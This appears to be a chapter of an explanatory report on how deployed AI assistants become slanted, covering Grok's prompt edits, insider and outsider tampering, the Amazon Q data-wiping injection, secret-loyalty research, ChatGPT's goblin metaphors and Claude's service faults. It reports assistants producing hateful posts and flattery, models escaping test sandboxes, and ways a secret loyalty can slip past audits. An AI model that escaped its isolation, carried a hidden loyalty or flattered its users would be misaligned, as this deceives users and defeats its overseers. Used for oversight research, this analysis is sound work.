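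The second change was live by then. On Tuesday the bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated the surname Steinberg as a sign of hatred towards white people. Jewish Insider reported that it also described in detail how to break into one user's home and rape the person. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the bot appeared to stop posting text that afternoon, and that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt the same day.

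xAI apologised late on Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) set out its explanation. A Monday-night update to code that feeds the bot had brought back instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Staff ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see which part matters, and identified three lines. The first told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". In a hateful thread, xAI said, these lines led the bot to join in. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in August that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple".

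The timing partly supports xAI's explanation, since the lines added that weekend had been in place for about two days before the worst posts. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had also praised Hitler within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016, because users baited it. But the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". An instruction to match other people's tone does not explain the widely shared example he pointed to, in which Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigotry and continued while several users objected, as TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

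xAI's list of culprits also left out the "politically incorrect" line that it had added at the weekend and removed on Tuesday. The revived line about offending the politically correct resembles it closely, so the two may have reinforced each other. Outsiders had little chance of testing this at the time. When Willison searched the published history of Grok's prompts, the old line about offending people was not there, as Willison wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025).

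### Why people noticed so quickly

Grok's bad replies on X were public posts, so other people, including many reporters, could see them, ask Grok similar questions and compare the results. ChatGPT's flattery appeared in private conversations, and other people learned of it only when users posted screenshots.

The content of the replies also made the changes easy to notice. Users could tell without comparing earlier answers that a question about baseball should not produce a paragraph on South African farmers, or that a chatbot should not recommend Hitler. If the May edit had applied only to questions about South Africa, each reply might have passed for an ordinary answer on a disputed subject.

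In February, an answer that left out Musk and Trump would not have looked strange by itself. The change was exposed partly because Grok had recently made headlines by naming both men as leading sources of misinformation, so people knew its earlier answer and were still asking. Users could also get Grok to repeat the instruction, which xAI had chosen not to hide. If the slant had been trained into the model's weights instead, there would have been no instruction to find.

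A chatbot's prompt is not always easy to extract. In July an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction. He later added that a display fault might explain it, and then that the model might have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search, but outsiders could not be sure which explanation was right.

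### xAI's remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and to invite comments on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

The July incident came less than eight weeks later. xAI says it saw the bad replies on the morning of Tuesday, 8 July, and began investigating at once. But the 16 hours that began at 11 PM on Monday ended at 3 PM on Tuesday, so the bot stayed online for at least three hours after staff had seen the problem. Reviewing edits to the prompt may not have helped much either. If xAI's account is right, a change to other code put old instructions back into use and nobody wrote new ones that night, so a reviewer would have had to check the full set of instructions the bot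 received.

xAI then deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the system that had let them back in. Lim's letter also mentioned extra tests before release. A group of senators had asked the company which of the checks promised in May it had actually put in place, in questions published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. Outsiders can't see staff permissions or a monitoring rota, so the published prompts are the one remedy that they can check for themselves.

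### What a published prompt reveals

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the prompt is the easiest place for a rogue employee or an impulsive chief executive to slant an assistant, because editing it requires no retraining. If the prompt is public, outsiders can see any such edit.

The New York Times used xAI's published prompts to measure the slant in Grok's answers. Reporters applied prompts from different dates to Grok through the API, in effect re-creating older versions of the bot, and asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (2025) describes one result. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the 16 May version declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the 6 July version said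 that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

The Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompt caused the difference.

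xAI disowned all three incidents, but these edits were company policy, and Musk sometimes announced them in advance. When Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounted. Publishing the prompts did not prevent any of this. Users sensed a tilt within days, but the Times's measurement appeared only in early September, about seven weeks after the last version it described.

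The method works only if the published text is what the assistant receives. The lines xAI blamed for the July posts were missing from the repository, so anyone who re-created the 8 July bot from the published prompts would have got a milder version than X users saw. Willison noted that staff updated the repository by hand and suggested that xAI update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

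A model's answers may also be slanted without any instruction to slant them. When Grok 4 came out on 9 July, users saw that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. The Decoder reported that its prompt included an instruction to find sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" but none to consult Musk. Willison attributed the searches to the model having learned that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company gave a similar account and, as Willison (2025) noted in *xAI*, added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Outsiders could see this fix in the published prompt, but the prompt could not have revealed the original problem, which they found because Grok 4 displayed its searches.

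It is less clear what happened after the February incident. Grok gave Euronews the plain answer "Elon Musk" in early March, but in tests in April it no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had trained the model further or adjusted its output. Differences in how people phrased the question, or in what Grok found when it searched, might also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked xAI to be open about these other controls too.

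The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish their model specifications too, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. A company could still publish one document and train on another, and the group relies on ordinary corporate law and whistleblower protections to guard against that.

### Whether xAI kept publishing

Most companies don't publish even an incomplete system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading assistants.

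xAI's record has since become patchy. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page dated the last update to its prompts to 2 September. Around May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity in the repository, put the latest change six months earlier. Perhaps xAI left Grok's instructions alone for half a year, but it had changed them at least three times between 6 and 15 July 2025, so it more likely stopped publishing some of the changes. An out-of-date prompt may be worse than none if readers take it for the current one.

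### Grok in 2026

No confirmed case from 2026 matches the three from 2025. In August, Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Grok attributed this to prompt injection, in which outsiders plant text that a model treats as instructions. If that is correct, xAI had changed nothing, but Grok had given contradictory accounts of its own instructions in May 2025. Days later, users got nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch.

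In October 2026 Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*. This may matter more in the long run than the changes to Grok's instructions, because Grok's published prompts would not show which company's model had written an answer, and a slant in Claude could reach people who believed they were using Grok.

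## Insiders and intruders who can change a released assistant

According to xAI, a single employee slanted Grok's answers about Musk and Trump in February 2025 without approval. Other people could do the same to a popular assistant, and some of them would be much harder to stop. In *AI Integrity*, a report for US policymakers, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank foreign governments as the most likely to tamper with a leading AI model and company insiders as moderately likely. The report is mostly about spying and sabotage, but anyone who wanted to slant a chatbot could use the same methods.

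### Who could get in

The last column of this table is largely an inference from who normally sees each kind of change.

| Who | Layers within easiest reach | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A lone employee | Whatever the job covers, such as the system prompt or post-training data | Colleagues who review changes |
| A senior executive | Every layer, through other people | The staff who carry out the order |
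| An outside intruder | Released software, the system prompt, or public text that the provider will train on | Security staff and outside researchers |
| A supplier | Purchased training data, search results, or its own hosted copy of the model | The provider, if it checks what it buys |
| An AI system working for the provider | Code and training examples that it writes | Staff and automatic monitors that follow its actions |

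An employee can change an assistant quickly by editing its system prompt, but colleagues can read the edit. Tampering with post-training data takes longer but is harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less carefully than text from the web, because they expect attacks from outsiders and underestimate the threat from their own staff. An insider can also study the filters that remove bad examples and write new examples that get past them. US law may also do little to deter insiders, since Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether computer-crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

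Senior executives can usually override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would investigate them. They also may not be breaking any rules. News networks and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, and an executive could describe a slant in the assistant as another such policy. Musk announced some of his changes to Grok in public.

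Outsiders can sometimes change a model without breaking in. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get around some of the model's safety limits. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a group that prompts a chatbot to give slanted answers and rates them thumbs-up, hoping the provider will train on the ratings. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that such ratings can shift a model, although in that case they came from ordinary users who weren't trying to change it.

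Suppliers are harder to check than employees because the provider sees only what the suppliers deliver. AI companies buy training data from firms such as Scale AI, and researchers have not yet worked out how a seller could prove that nobody had altered the data.

An AI system can be an insider too. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code Cherny contributed in December 2025. AI models also write training examples for other models, and they can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, provided both models come from the same base. A slant could spread this way without any person or AI intending it.

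There is already evidence that models can get past their makers' controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, admits that during cybersecurity tests OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and nothing suggests that the models tried to change ChatGPT's opinions. But a company builds its next models on its research infrastructure, so a model with access to that infrastructure could in principle affect later models.

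### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant for programmers. One way to use it is through an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reported nearly one million installations of the extension.

On 13 July 2025, an outsider changed the extension's public source code to instruct the assistant to wipe data. According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud computing business, the outsider had obtained an access token (a digital key) with more permissions than it should have had. Amazon's release process then automatically included the outsider's code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

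Outside security researchers spotted and reported the change. Amazon had revoked the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version by the evening of 23 July, when AWS published *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The altered version was therefore available for about six days, and the instruction had been in the public code for about ten. The figure of one million is an upper limit on the altered version's reach, because it counts everyone who had installed the extension, including people who may not have updated it that week.

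The instruction did no damage because a syntax error stopped it from running. In its first notice, Amazon referred only to a "potentially unapproved code modification" that somebody had "attempted". In its fuller account, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension.

The error may also have delayed discovery, since programmers who lost files would have complained. If the instruction had merely favoured one company's products, someone would probably have had to read the code to find it. Outsiders could read the Amazon extension's code because it was public, but only the provider's staff can do this for most chatbots.

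The intruder only needed to get one instruction into the software around the model, and never touched the model's weights. Amazon then distributed the instruction through its own release process.

### Hidden loyalties

A text instruction is easy to understand once someone finds it. Hidden loyalties, which researchers usually call secret loyalties, are harder to find because they are trained into the model. Such a model covertly favours one person or group but otherwise behaves normally.

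Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that hidden loyalties in AI systems could help a small group seize power. Coups normally depend on people who can refuse to take part, such as soldiers and officials. If AI systems do more of their work, a would-be ruler needs fewer willing people and more control over the systems. A company's chief executive with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use its skill in research and hacking to build loyalties into AI systems "that others cannot detect". Governments and armies might then adopt these systems, believing they were neutral.

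Slanting a chatbot is a much smaller act than staging a coup, but the same technique could be used for both. A model might answer political questions fairly in every standard test and favour one candidate only when a user seemed undecided and lived in a closely contested district.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental models of this kind. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged a user with extreme views to act on them in a way that would help a particular politician. In others, the user lacked such views or the politician was someone else, and the model refused. The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of those without the extreme views,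 and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then looked for the loyalty by black-box auditing, studying the model's answers without seeing its weights or training data. They used five sets of hand-written prompts and an automated auditor called Petri, and varied how much the auditor knew. The hand-written prompts never exposed the loyalty unless they named the politician, even when they included the kind of conversation that would trigger it. When they did name him or her, the best result was five of 30 attempts (17%). Without the name, Petri also could not reliably tell the trained models from ordinary ones.

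An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary by name, but with 200 politicians, 50 possible triggers and 20 test conversations for each pair, this would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider that prohibitively expensive. A large AI company could probably afford it, but few outside groups could, and the search would still fail if the right name or trigger was missing from the list.

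Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was part of the attack, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from the attack. At one in 32, one of the three top-rated conversations did, which the researchers say is still enough to start an investigation. However, the attack conversations encouraged political violence, so they were fairly easy to recognise. The monitor would probably not rate a polite answer that gave a senator slightly too much credit as worrying at all.

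### Can anyone build one and keep it secret?

One objection is that hidden loyalties are still hard to build. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to teach a model to respond to a fixed trigger phrase. The flexible loyalty took the full training set of 60,000 conversations and still failed about 30% of the time. When they left out the examples in which the model should refuse, the model also favoured other politicians in about a fifth of the test conversations. The loyalty was unreliable in unfamiliar conversations too, which helped it escape the audits but would make it less useful to whoever planted it.

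Banerjee and Aarne distinguish these narrow loyalties from scheming for a beneficiary in any situation, which they judged models were not yet capable of. That judgement may not hold for long. This year OpenAI's models found their own way out of a test environment, which takes planning, as scheming does.

The other difficulty is secrecy, because training a leading model involves many people, any of whom might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 5% chance of exposing it within a year, independently of the others. A plan known to ten people has a 40% chance of coming out, while one known to two has only about a 10% chance. Exclusive access matters so much to Davidson and colleagues' argument because an executive who can give the work to AI systems needs fewer human accomplices. The secrecy objection is much stronger at a company where people still prepare the data, run the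 training and check the results.

Examining the weights may also reveal a loyalty. Researchers have caught some planted triggers with simple probes, which detect telltale patterns inside a model as it runs. Lamerton and Roger did not try this on their models. Outsiders can't probe ChatGPT or Claude because the weights are private, so probing offers little protection against a company's own leaders.

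A slant that shows up in every political answer is much harder to hide from an auditor. Banerjee and Aarne call it the least concerning form of tampering because evaluators can find it by asking a model about sensitive subjects many times. This works for a large and consistent slant, but smaller ones require the statistical tests that researchers have developed for altered models. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Even after a slant is found, engineers may struggle to trace it to particular training examples or remove it without making the model worse at other things.

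### What the usual controls can stop

Software companies have long protected releases from their own staff, and most of their methods would work for an AI assistant. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any new model before it reaches the public and that someone independent verify that the deployed model is the one approved.

The value of a second approver depends on whether the two approvers decide independently. If two engineers must both approve an edit, and each independently has a 1% chance of going along with an improper one, it gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If the chief executive has asked for the edit and each engineer's chance of agreeing is 80%, it gets through 64% of the time.

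Signing a release protects a model from changes after approval. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and an authorised person signs it. The company's servers can then refuse to run any model whose hash does not match. This would detect a swap of the approved weights for a slanted set, but not a slant already in the approved version. It is also hard to use during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

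The system prompt needs its own signature. Even then, signing would not have stopped the Amazon Q release, because the official process built and published the altered version.

Logs that nobody can edit help establish who made a change and when. A company can keep them on storage that accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete old ones. Such a log would have let xAI identify who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025. However, a log deters people only if someone outside their control reads it. Complete records of training are expensive, and storing a copy of the model at every step would create what Banerjee and Aarne call "major storage bottlenecks".

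Separation of duties means that the person who writes a change cannot also approve or release it. Banerjee and Aarne would extend this to the filters for training data, so that no one person knows how all of them work. They admit that this slows people down and concentrates power among the few who understand the whole pipeline. A company can test the filters by planting bad examples and checking whether they get through. Some of the examples would have to be political to test whether the filters catch a political slant.

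Most of these controls slow changes down. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt overnight in April 2025 to reduce its flattery, and a slow approval process would have left users with the faulty version for longer. A second approver on call could handle such emergencies, so the need for speed is a weak reason to let one person alone edit a prompt that reaches a billion people.

### When the order comes from the top

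These controls do little against a chief executive if the people who approve changes, keep the logs and hold the signing keys all work for that person. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. The board is therefore the main internal check on an improper order, but it can act only if someone reports the order to it.

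OpenAI has not always acted on its employees' warnings about security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

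Those warnings were about security, a goal that executives and staff at least shared. If an executive ordered a slant in the assistant's answers, an engineer who objected would be complaining to the person who ordered it.

The remaining option is to tell someone outside the company. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking, but it may be legal to give a chatbot a political slant. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes making it illegal for an AI company to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework, so that existing protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. This would protect an employee who reported a political slant only if the framework included a promise about it.

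### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased model weights. These controls make it harder for one person to steal or replace a model. The framework also counts "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a serious risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, so a slant could reach users before the company had measured it.

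OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the whole path from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarised the main measures:

- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.
- Monitors cover most uses of OpenAI's models, including every internal use that involves tools.
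- A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group.

Most of this is about a model that escapes or disobeys. OpenAI tests whether a model follows its intended behaviour before giving it to employees, which should help catch a slant that came from an intruder, a supplier or another AI system. The test would not catch a slant that the company's leaders wanted, because it would be part of the intended behaviour. The disclosure rule has a similar weakness, since the Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's leaders.

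OpenAI also wants written safety evidence before any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use. A record of every reward signal and who chose it would help anyone investigating a slant in a model, because GPT-4o learned to flatter during reinforcement learning.

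One security goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. According to Blockchain News, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for signs of insider threats. Blockchain News also reports that outside reviewers will see Anthropic's risk reports with few or no passages removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets rules for choosing those reviewers and giving them access.

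In November, OpenAI began testing the measure most likely to expose an order from a company's leaders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure space on site. The arrangements cover conversations with employees, disputes with the company and publication of the results. An engineer who objected to a slant in ChatGPT could tell these assessors without going to the press, but they could investigate only if the scope agreed with OpenAI allowed it.

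## The slow spread of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

An assistant can also pick up a habit that nobody intended. Over several releases in 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers that had nothing to do with folklore. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced most of this to the training of one optional personality, called "Nerdy". It was one of the personalities OpenAI offered after promising users a choice of them as a remedy for the flattery update of April 2025.

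OpenAI had recognised the flattery about two days after the rollout finished, but it needed months to explain the goblin metaphors. By then the next model was already in training with the same habit.

### How the habit grew

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins evidently began at least seven months before OpenAI measured it. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) describes a May 2026 search of one person's old chats, which found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o conversation from 23 November 2024 and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. One person's chats can't show how common the words were. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before the company first saw it.

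OpenAI first counted ChatGPT's uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across both words a few times asked staff to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

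These are relative increases, which can sound large even when the word remains rare. If one answer in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, a 175% rise would bring the rate to 2.75 in 10,000, and hardly any user would notice.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. In March 2026, a user called pants2 complained of seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation, in a thread on the forum Hacker News titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One reply had included the warning "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Other people saw no goblins. Ace Linguist never saw any in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and suspected that a casual tone prompted them.

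OpenAI's figures also varied widely between personalities. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduced a chart of the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Roughly how many times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Professional and Efficient | Little change or a slight fall | About 1 |

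### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.4, OpenAI sorted ChatGPT's answers by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its answers mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as those of the other personalities. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That explained some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that something in training was making it grow from one release to the next.

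The investigators then used Codex to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Matching the tasks matters because a question about a fantasy game may call for a goblin. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

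Goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

OpenAI also argued that an internet fashion would have affected the personalities more evenly. Ace Linguist had suggested Tumblr and Reddit as a source, since people there like to call themselves goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both sites. The two explanations are compatible, because the model may have learned the words from social media and used them occasionally, and the Nerdy reward may then have made them common. The reward is unlikely to explain the goblins of March 2025, since OpenAI had not yet promised a menu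 of personalities.

### How it spread beyond the Nerdy personality

Nerdy was a system prompt placed in front of a shared model, so rewarding Nerdy answers changed the weights used for everyone else's answers too. In training, some of the model's playful answers mentioned creatures. The reward favoured those answers, and the model wrote more of them. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which reinforced the habit even without the reward. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 turned up many containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

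The evidence for the last step is weaker than for the others. OpenAI showed that the examples existed, but it reported no comparison with a model trained without them. The chart by personality is also less clear than the training result, since goblin mentions rose about fortyfold in Nerdy but hardly changed in Professional and Efficient. The more sober prompts for those two personalities may have suppressed the habit.

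In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that help explain when such a habit spreads. They trained small open models on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt throughout each training run, and then tested the models under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the model Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt described a particular character, the rates were 63.8% under that prompt and 0.4% under others. The habit was also mostly confined to the training prompt when that prompt copied the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

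Going by that result alone, ChatGPT's goblin metaphors should have stayed within the Nerdy personality. But the outcome changed when the researchers trained the model on goblin answers first with no system prompt and then with a character. After both rounds, the model mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers in character and 68.0% elsewhere. The first round had already raised the rate elsewhere to 46.4%, so the second added about 22 percentage points there, compared with almost nothing when it was the only training.

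ChatGPT was probably closer to this second case, because it already used the words now and then in ordinary conversation, and the reused examples would have made them more frequent there. This inference comes from small models that learned by copying examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned the habit at least partly through rewards.

### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 missed them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creature mentions and filtered out examples containing creature words. The investigators added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

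OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it knew the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies commit a whole data centre to a training run for months and have little influence over it once it starts. A company can therefore find a fault in one model too late to keep it out of the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more broadly that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones.

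For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. Codex's code is public, so people found the instruction and shared it. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

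The model still had the habit, and OpenAI published a command to delete the line for users who wanted the goblin metaphors back. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. Adding a system prompt with instructions to refuse them cut acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

By the autumn, people were complaining about other things. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected public comments on the models available on 1 October for *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. The comments on GPT-6 Astra were about dense wording and repeated explanations. The selection was small and informal, so it is only weak evidence that the filters worked.

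### How far the case resembles a political slant

A political slant could spread in much the same way. Suppose a company offered a "blunt" personality, and the reward for bluntness happened to favour answers calling public institutions corrupt. Nobody would have asked for a political change, and most users would never select the setting. The goblin case shows that a preference learned through one setting can still reach people who use the default, and can remain after that setting is removed.

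Training can spread habits of judgement as well as vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues also trained models under character prompts to praise users whose arithmetic was right. The models then endorsed wrong arithmetic in 67.1% of answers under those prompts and 46.1% under other prompts, though they might have endorsed some of it without the training. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described a wider pattern of seemingly ordinary training changing a model's values and goals.

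Once people were talking about the goblins, LM Arena, a site where the public compares models, confirmed the rise within a day by counting creature words in its own traffic. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this side effect only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. A slant in how a model frames ambiguous questions would be much harder to find because it has no such noun. The essay also suggests that habits spread from one setting to another far more often than people notice, which is plausible, but unnoticed cases are hard to count.

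The goblin metaphors appeared mostly in relaxed conversation, so tests using short questions could miss them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of testing successive GPT models with short questions, each asked ten times. GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did, though GPT-5.5 used goblin metaphors more often. The article took the results as evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI's account soon showed otherwise. One commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour was getting the metaphors every other turn.

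An investigator looking for a slant might not know what to count. For example, an assistant might mention possible job losses in 80% of its answers about raising the minimum wage, then in 60% after several releases. Each answer might still be accurate and well written. To detect the change, somebody would have to decide in advance that job losses belong in a good answer, look for them in any wording, and have the old answers for comparison. People on different sides of the issue would disagree about the first step. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish counting a model's phrases from checking whether it endorsed something it shouldn't have. They also point out that banning words can leave the judgements behind them unchanged, so the filter OpenAI used on goblins would do little about a missing argument.

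The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI saw a 175% rise in November and let the matter rest because goblins are harmless. It would presumably have acted faster if the rise had been in praise for one political party. But someone would have had to measure that praise, and the November check included goblins only because one researcher had happened to encounter them. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model's answers would break its rules, one category of violation at a time, so a habit that fits no category would not show up in the estimates.

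The case also provides no evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. OpenAI counted words in answers but did not study their readers, and a goblin metaphor contains no position for a reader to adopt.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained a model under one system prompt while penalising any change in its answers when no system prompt was present. This cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the habit stayed just as strong under the training prompt. Because the penalty applies to every kind of change, it could in principle hold back a slant that nobody had thought of. But it would also preserve any slant the default assistant already had, and it offers little protection when the faulty reward applies to the default assistant itself, as the thumbs-up ratings did in GPT-4o's training.

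## Claude's partial failures of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's flattering update reached every ChatGPT user, and people recognised the fault within a day. Anthropic has had two episodes in which faults reached only some users or some of their requests, and both took weeks to resolve. In August and September 2025, errors on Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. In March and April 2026, changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a similar effect. The company published a postmortem after each episode, tracing the faults to the software that runs or surrounds the model, not to new weights.

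| Change | Who or what it affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 5 August 2025; fix began 4 September |
| Stray characters | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| Faulty choice of words | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 |
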